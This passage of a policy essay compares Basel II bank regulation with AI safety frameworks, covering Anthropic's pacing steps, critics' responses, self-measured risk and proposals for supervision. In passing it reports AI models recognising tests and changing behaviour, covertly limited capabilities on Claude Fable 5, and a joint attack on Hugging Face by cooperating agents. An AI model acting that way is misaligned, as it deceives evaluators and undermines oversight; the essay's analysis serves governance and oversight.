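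On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out concrete steps. Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wanted the wait to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. He proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, but thought that even two weeks would prevent a new model from starting work on its successor immediately.

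People who had wanted a slowdown reacted coolly. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, welcomed the direction. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argued that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, and therefore an agreement with China. He wanted a pause in AI research as soon as possible, while Amodei considered a pause infeasible and undesirable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the 14-day waiting period inadequate. He assumed for the sake of argument that six more generations of models would separate the start of full self-improvement from the level of capability that worried him, in which case the waiting periods would total 84 days.

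That calculation leaves out any time that might be gained if evaluators found something alarming and Anthropic extended the wait. Anthropic says it may extend it, and has promised to postpone training further if it is not satisfied with its safety work by January. But Anthropic alone will decide whether it is satisfied.

The call for a slower pace was partly met. Anthropic accepted the principle and some delay. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, with new safeguards required at each step. OpenAI's proposal lacked the shared tests it needed to be usable. Staff doubts also continued, with Axios reporting in November that employees of both companies feared their most advanced internal models could become too capable to release safely. Some questioned whether to train stronger models before better safety methods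 existed, Axios reported.

### Criticism that changed a policy

A few critics got most of what they wanted. SaferAI helped G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, write its framework, which includes a risk committee, yearly outside audits and a way for staff to report breaches anonymously. The framework came third of the twelve in SaferAI's study with 24%, ahead of those of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. SaferAI was scoring a text it had worked on, which it disclosed, but the audits and the committee are easy to check. G42 also builds less powerful models than the leading developers, so strict promises may be easier for it to make.

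The quickest reversal concerned a policy on one model, not a safety framework. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it secretly limited how well the model could help with AI research. Researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the company withdrew the policy the day after the launch. The critics were the model's users, they could describe exactly what they wanted undone, and undoing it did not require Anthropic to slow down.

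## Which lessons of the Basel case carry over to AI

The record of Basel II is useful to people who worry about AI only if the two cases are alike in the ways that matter. The argument from analogy has four steps:

1. In banking and in AI, the rules depend on measurements made by the companies that the rules are supposed to restrain.
2. Critics find the same kinds of fault in those measurements.
3. The conditions that led the Basel Committee to discount its critics also exist in AI.
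4. Critics of AI companies should therefore expect similar neglect, and better procedures could prevent it.

The last step combines the claim that officials are likely to neglect warnings with the claim that procedures could prevent this. Even if the first is true, the second needs separate evidence that some procedure has made officials listen.

### Companies that measure themselves

AI developers have more control over measuring their own risks than banks had under Basel II. In the IRB approach, the Committee wrote the formula and a supervisor had to approve the bank's model, whereas an AI developer writes its own safety framework and judges most of the results itself. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* calls the frameworks "voluntary, self-authored and self-enforced", though European and Californian rules have since added some outside oversight.

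Outsiders also have less to compare the results with in AI. When Northern Rock moved to Basel II, its risk-weighted assets fell by £15 billion, but anyone could see that its total assets had not changed. Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, points out that when a developer redefines a dangerous capability, outsiders cannot tell a real safety improvement from a reclassification. The computing power used to train a model is the nearest equivalent to total assets, but it is a poor guide to danger. AI regulators therefore have no fallback like the leverage ratio, which banking regulators could use to limit gaming because assets were easy to count.

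### Endogenous risk and interacting agents

AI agents can create a similar endogenous risk because they also react to one another. Testing a single agent would have missed the joint attack on Hugging Face, just as testing the Millennium Bridge with one walker would have missed its fault.

The mechanisms differ, however. Banks that have to sell can harm one another without communicating, because each sale lowers a price that affects them all. A supervisor who knew every bank's holdings and limits could estimate the damage with a formula. The OpenAI agents cooperated through a message board, and no comparable formula exists for how 1,200 agents influence one another. The academics also blamed regulation for making banks act alike, but AI safety frameworks are probably too loose to make models act alike.

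The match is much closer where AI systems trade in financial markets. The LSE's Systemic Risk Centre (2025) expects them to smooth small price movements in calm periods but act together under stress, which makes extreme moves more likely and more severe. Daníelsson, Shin and Zigrand's model produced similar results for banks with VaR limits. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) add that AI helps firms optimise against existing rules and speeds up crises. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2026), the OECD and the Financial Stability Board have named AI as a possible new source of systemic risk, partly because many institutions depend on the same few suppliers.

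*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes stress tests that would expose many firms' models to the same shock and include the effects of their reactions, which the Basel Committee's stress tests left out. It also proposes extra capital requirements for firms with very similar models. Like the academics' warning in 2001, the proposal rests on a theoretical model, so regulators could again ask for evidence from real markets.

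Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, lists links through which trouble could spread between AI companies, such as shared base models, training data, cloud providers and software tools. He proposes a public coordinator to look for patterns across companies, such as the same trick for getting round safeguards working at two of them. But he concedes that banks reported data for decades before regulators could measure such links, and that equivalent measurements for AI do not exist yet.

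### Procyclicality and competition

Under Basel II, capital requirements fell in a boom because measured risk fell, without anyone deciding to relax them. AI developers, by contrast, have deliberately weakened their promises, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause, and some did so while warning that the danger was growing. AI has also had no downturn in which a regulator could release a buffer.

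Mehta nevertheless adapts the countercyclical buffer. In his version, safeguards tighten when capabilities advance quickly and relax when progress slows. An index of recent progress at the largest developers would guide the regulator, as the ratio of credit to GDP does for banks. The regulator would have to explain its decision in public but could depart from the index. If progress never slowed, the buffer would amount to a permanently higher minimum.

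Competition between countries is a better parallel. A country that was strict during a boom put its own banks at a disadvantage until Basel III made foreign banks apply the local buffer rate too. AI developers describe the same problem when they say that pausing alone would let rivals take the lead, and a rule covering every company in a market would reduce it.

*AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) makes this case for the United States. Thomas wants Congress to require leading developers to join a body like FINRA, through which American brokers write and enforce their own rules under government oversight. FINRA has more than 3,000 members, but Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen, each with great political influence. He thinks so few companies would be easier to watch, but each would also be harder to overrule.

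### Gaming by companies and by models

Mehta calls the parallel between gaming in banking and in AI "exact". He proposes scoring a model by multiplying its training compute by two factors between 0 and 1, one for how independently it can act and one for how many systems and users it can reach. A company that rated its model's autonomy at 0.4 instead of 0.8 would halve the score without changing the model, much as a bank could hold less capital by reporting a lower probability of default.

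He bases his remedy on the Basel output floor, which stops a bank's modelled risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of the figure under the standardised approach. If the standardised figure is 100 and the bank's model gives 50, the bank must use 72.5. An AI company would likewise have to publish its own score beside one taken from a standard table.

The Basel parallel holds for AI companies but not for their models. An AI model may recognise a test and change its behaviour even when its developer wants an accurate result, whereas a loan doesn't change because a supervisor is examining it. A large enough penalty can deter a bank from filing a false report. It cannot deter a model in the same way, although it can give the developer a reason to test more carefully.

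Economists found signs of gaming in Germany by comparing the default probabilities banks reported with the interest rates they charged. Evaluators could look for similar evidence inside AI companies, such as tight internal restrictions on a model the company describes as safe. They would need access that outsiders have only begun to get.

### Are critics muted in the same way?

Large banks shaped Basel II by reaching officials early, and research on American rule-making suggests that this advantage is common. Chuck Downing and two co-authors used a language model to classify more than 65,000 letters about 417 rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed between 1995 and 2024. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?*, the proposed rules matched firms' stated views 64% of the time and small investors' views 39% of the time. Firms' advantage was much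 smaller in the rules the SEC adopted, so most of it arose before the public could comment. Downing and his co-authors caution that agreement between a firm and a rule does not prove that the firm influenced the rule. Libgober (2020), in *Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking*, used share prices to estimate what lobbying the Federal Reserve was worth to companies, and found that private meetings were worth more than written comments.

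AI developers started even earlier, because they wrote the first safety frameworks themselves, and the European Code and California's law now call for similar documents. *After Dodd-Frank* describes how financial regulators also rely on concepts and tools that the industry supplies.

As in the Basel case, no one in AI is responsible for system-wide risk. According to Mehta, neither of the two American agencies that he would choose to collect reports of AI incidents has the power to demand them. But decisions are easier to reopen in AI. A developer can revise its framework within months, though not necessarily in the way critics want, whereas the Basel Committee took two decades to choose a replacement for its 1996 VaR rule.

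### Where the two cases differ

No AI body resembles the Basel Committee. Critics of Basel II had to persuade one group that decided unanimously, and success would have affected banks in many countries. Critics of AI companies can go to the European Commission, an American state or each developer, which gives them more chances to succeed, but a success may bind only one company. AI developers also have no shared measure of risk, whereas banks' VaR models all estimated the same number, though their results differed widely.

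Loss data for AI are also scarce. Daníelsson could test VaR models on a decade of market prices, but nobody has a similar record of AI disasters. In this respect AI resembles operational risk more than market risk. The gap is smaller for the worst events, because financial crises are also rare and unlike one another, as Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) point out. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes reverse stress testing, which suits such cases because it can start without a long history of losses. A firm assumes that it has failed and works backward to the conditions that would cause the failure.

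Problems become apparent much faster in AI. The financial crisis came six years after the academics' warning, but OpenAI and Anthropic both announced changes within about two months of the attack on Hugging Face. Quick feedback helps critics, though it gives supervisors less time to judge what it means. Mehta adds that a central bank can lend freely to stop a financial panic, but nothing equivalent exists for an AI system that has spread out of control.

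Many critics of AI companies work for them. The BIS economists who shared the academics' concerns had good contacts but could not withhold anything the Basel Committee needed. AI researchers can resign, and their employers would struggle to replace them, but they depend on those employers for pay and access to unreleased models.

The most important difference is that AI developers publicly accept many of the criticisms. Officials denied that VaR rules would make banks sell together, whereas Anthropic's chief executive has called for slower progress. Critics of AI companies are therefore less likely than Basel's critics to meet silence and more likely to meet agreement followed by a small step, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait when Lifland had called for years of slower progress. Developers still reject expensive requests outright, as Anthropic did when it gave up its promise to pause.

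### Borrowing from bank regulation

Several people have recommended bank regulation as a model for regulating AI. Verdict reported that Pablo Hernández de Cos did so when he chaired the Basel Committee. According to Central Banking's *Banks’ AI models are flawed*, he also told the Institute of International Finance, the lobby that had promoted internal ratings, that AI models rely heavily on historical patterns and fail to capture how people behave under stress. The academics had made much the same complaint about VaR models.

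The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, published a proposal to regulate each AI developer as a whole, as governments do with banks, instead of regulating each model. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills would let officials read internal documents, interview staff, observe meetings and delay products. He thinks giving officials discretion suits a field where fixed rules soon go out of date. But he warns they may defer to companies that pay far higher salaries, use their powers arbitrarily, take on too many tasks or attract hackers.

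Bank supervisors already have such powers, and their record is mixed. The former Federal Reserve governor Tarullo (2026) recalls that Congress held a hearing called "A Failure of Supervision" two months after the American bank failures of 2023. A member of Congress, a government auditor and a bank lobbyist all criticised the supervision of Silicon Valley Bank.

The IRSG (2026), a British financial industry group, doubts that AI needs rules of its own. It argues that Basel covers particular activities, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology to which each industry's existing rules will apply. That argument works for a bank's lending model, but the existing rules do little about agents that a developer has not released.

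Mehta's harshest objection to his own plan is that scores and buffers could look rigorous when the conditions that make them work are missing. He would treat the scores as provisional and test them in exercises first. The history of operational risk supports testing first, because the Basel Committee let banks model it in 2004 and abandoned the models 13 years later.

### A duty to answer

The Basel Committee did not have to answer anyone who wrote to it, but American agencies must respond to significant comments. The Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on rule-making, does not explicitly say so, and the duty has mostly rested on lower-court decisions, according to the law blog Notice & Comment. In *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court put an air pollution rule on hold because the agency had given no reasoned response to a concern raised in comments.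 Another court struck down an SEC rule on share repurchases, partly because the SEC had failed to respond to comments (Cooley PubCo, 2024). The United States Chamber of Commerce brought that case, so the duty also helps industry, which can afford to sue.

Agencies often answer objections without acting on them. Stuart Shapiro, in the Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?*, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that people raised about economically important rules. Requests for clearer wording succeeded more than half the time, but objections to substance succeeded much less often. Agencies gave their most detailed answers to legal objections but rarely changed a policy because of them. Prasad, in *Are Agencies Responsive to Mass Comment Campaigns*, reports a similar pattern for about 1,000 campaigns on 21 environmental rules. In the SEC study, officials cited academics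 and other experts far more often than the experts' influence on the rules would predict.

If the Committee had been required to answer its critics, it would have had to explain in 2001 why it preferred VaR to expected shortfall, though it might well have kept VaR anyway.

American aviation has a stronger version. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but cannot make rules. When it sends a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, 49 USC 1135 requires the Secretary to reply in writing within 90 days, say whether they will adopt all, part or none of it, and give reasons for a refusal. The NTSB then evaluates the response.

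By early 2007, recipients had implemented 82% of the NTSB's more than 12,100 recommendations, according to AIN's *NTSB* (2007). But InvestigateTV's later *Up in the Air* examined 1,396 recommendations that the NTSB had sent to the aviation regulator since 2000 and found that in nearly a quarter of cases, the NTSB judged the response unacceptable or had to issue a new recommendation after another crash.

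Even so, the NTSB persuades more often than people who comment on draft rules, partly because it has permanent staff who follow up on its recommendations for years. It also usually writes after an accident whose cause it has established, whereas the academics were warning about a crisis that had not yet happened. The aviation model therefore suits AI incidents better than it suits forecasts. Developers could have to respond in writing to each recommendation that an outside investigator makes after an event such as the Hugging Face attack.

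### Tests, reviews, a system-wide body and funded critics

Nobody measured how many banks would reach their limits in a crisis, although the Committee had quickly collected figures from banks on what its draft would cost them.

Critics and AI developers could agree on a test and its consequences before either side sees the result. For example, they might test a model for a dangerous capability twice, the second time after removing every sign that it is a test. If the scores differ by more than ten percentage points, the developer would have to treat the model as dangerous. The 1996 backtesting rule for VaR also set the test and its consequences in advance, but it often passed bad models, so an agreed test also needs enough data to detect faults.

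With scheduled reviews, critics would not have to get a subject reopened. Walters (2019) found that petitions asking American agencies to make or change rules are rarely transformative. Mehta suggests a review at least once a year and a faster process for new dangers. AI developers already revise their frameworks often, so they should publish each change and the reason for it.

After 2008, governments made some bodies responsible for system-wide financial risk, but politics affects how they carry out that role. Mehta notes that the United States tightened its process for naming systemically important firms in 2023 and proposed a partial reversal in 2026. He warns that an AI coordinator could use safety reports for surveillance or to punish companies that have fallen out of political favour. He would limit how officials may use the data and make the law expire unless legislators renew it.

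Public money for independent critics might also help. The Regulatory Review's *When Money Talks, Agencies Listen* summarises research by Daniel Carpenter and co-authors on the rules that followed the American Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Wealthier organisations had more success in changing these rules, and the main reason seems to be that they could pay for legal and technical expertise. A levy on AI developers could fund critics, much as industry fees fund FINRA's $1.3 billion budget, as long as the developers did not choose the critics.

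### What critics could do differently

Officials often copy wording that interest groups suggest into a final rule, according to research cited by Dwidar and Thomas (2024). The seven academics offered the Basel Committee no such text. Critics of AI frameworks could suggest replacing "meaningful uplift" with a threshold that a developer can test, but they need to check that the test is practical. With the usual statistical standards, detecting a rise in beginners' success rate from 10% to 15% takes about 680 people with the model and 680 without it, while detecting a rise from 10% to 30% takes about 60 in each group. A critic who wants the lower threshold should therefore say who will pay for a trial with nearly 1,400 people.

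Good text and numbers do not guarantee that regulators will act quickly. Expected shortfall had a precise formula in 2001, but they took 15 years to adopt it. Timing probably matters as much. The SEC study suggests that critics should speak to officials before a rule is drafted, and share a position with other groups where they can. Grossmann, who interviewed the political scientist Maraam Dwidar for a podcast, reports her finding that agencies respond to diverse coalitions. A joint proposal from security researchers, insurers and company employees may therefore have more influence than separate letters from each group.

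### The cost of heeding every warning

A regulator that followed all the academics' advice would have dropped the capital requirement for operational risk a few years before large banks paid tens of billions of dollars in fines. Advisers also disagree. The academics wanted supervisors to have discretion, while the American deposit insurer wanted a fixed ratio. Objections can lead an agency to abandon a useful rule, because it often finds dropping a proposal easier than rewriting it, as Downing and his co-authors point out.

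In principle, a precaution is worth taking if

p × L > C

where p is the amount by which it lowers the probability of a loss, L is the size of the loss and C is the cost of the precaution. If delaying a model costs $2 billion and the feared loss is $1 trillion, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the probability by more than 0.2 percentage points. Nobody can measure so small a change for an event without precedent. Critics can always say that p is larger and companies that it is smaller, and a large enough L would justify almost any delay.

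Regulators and developers can still begin with the warnings that are easy to check. For example, an AI developer can find out, with little delay to a launch, whether a model behaves differently when it seems to be under test.
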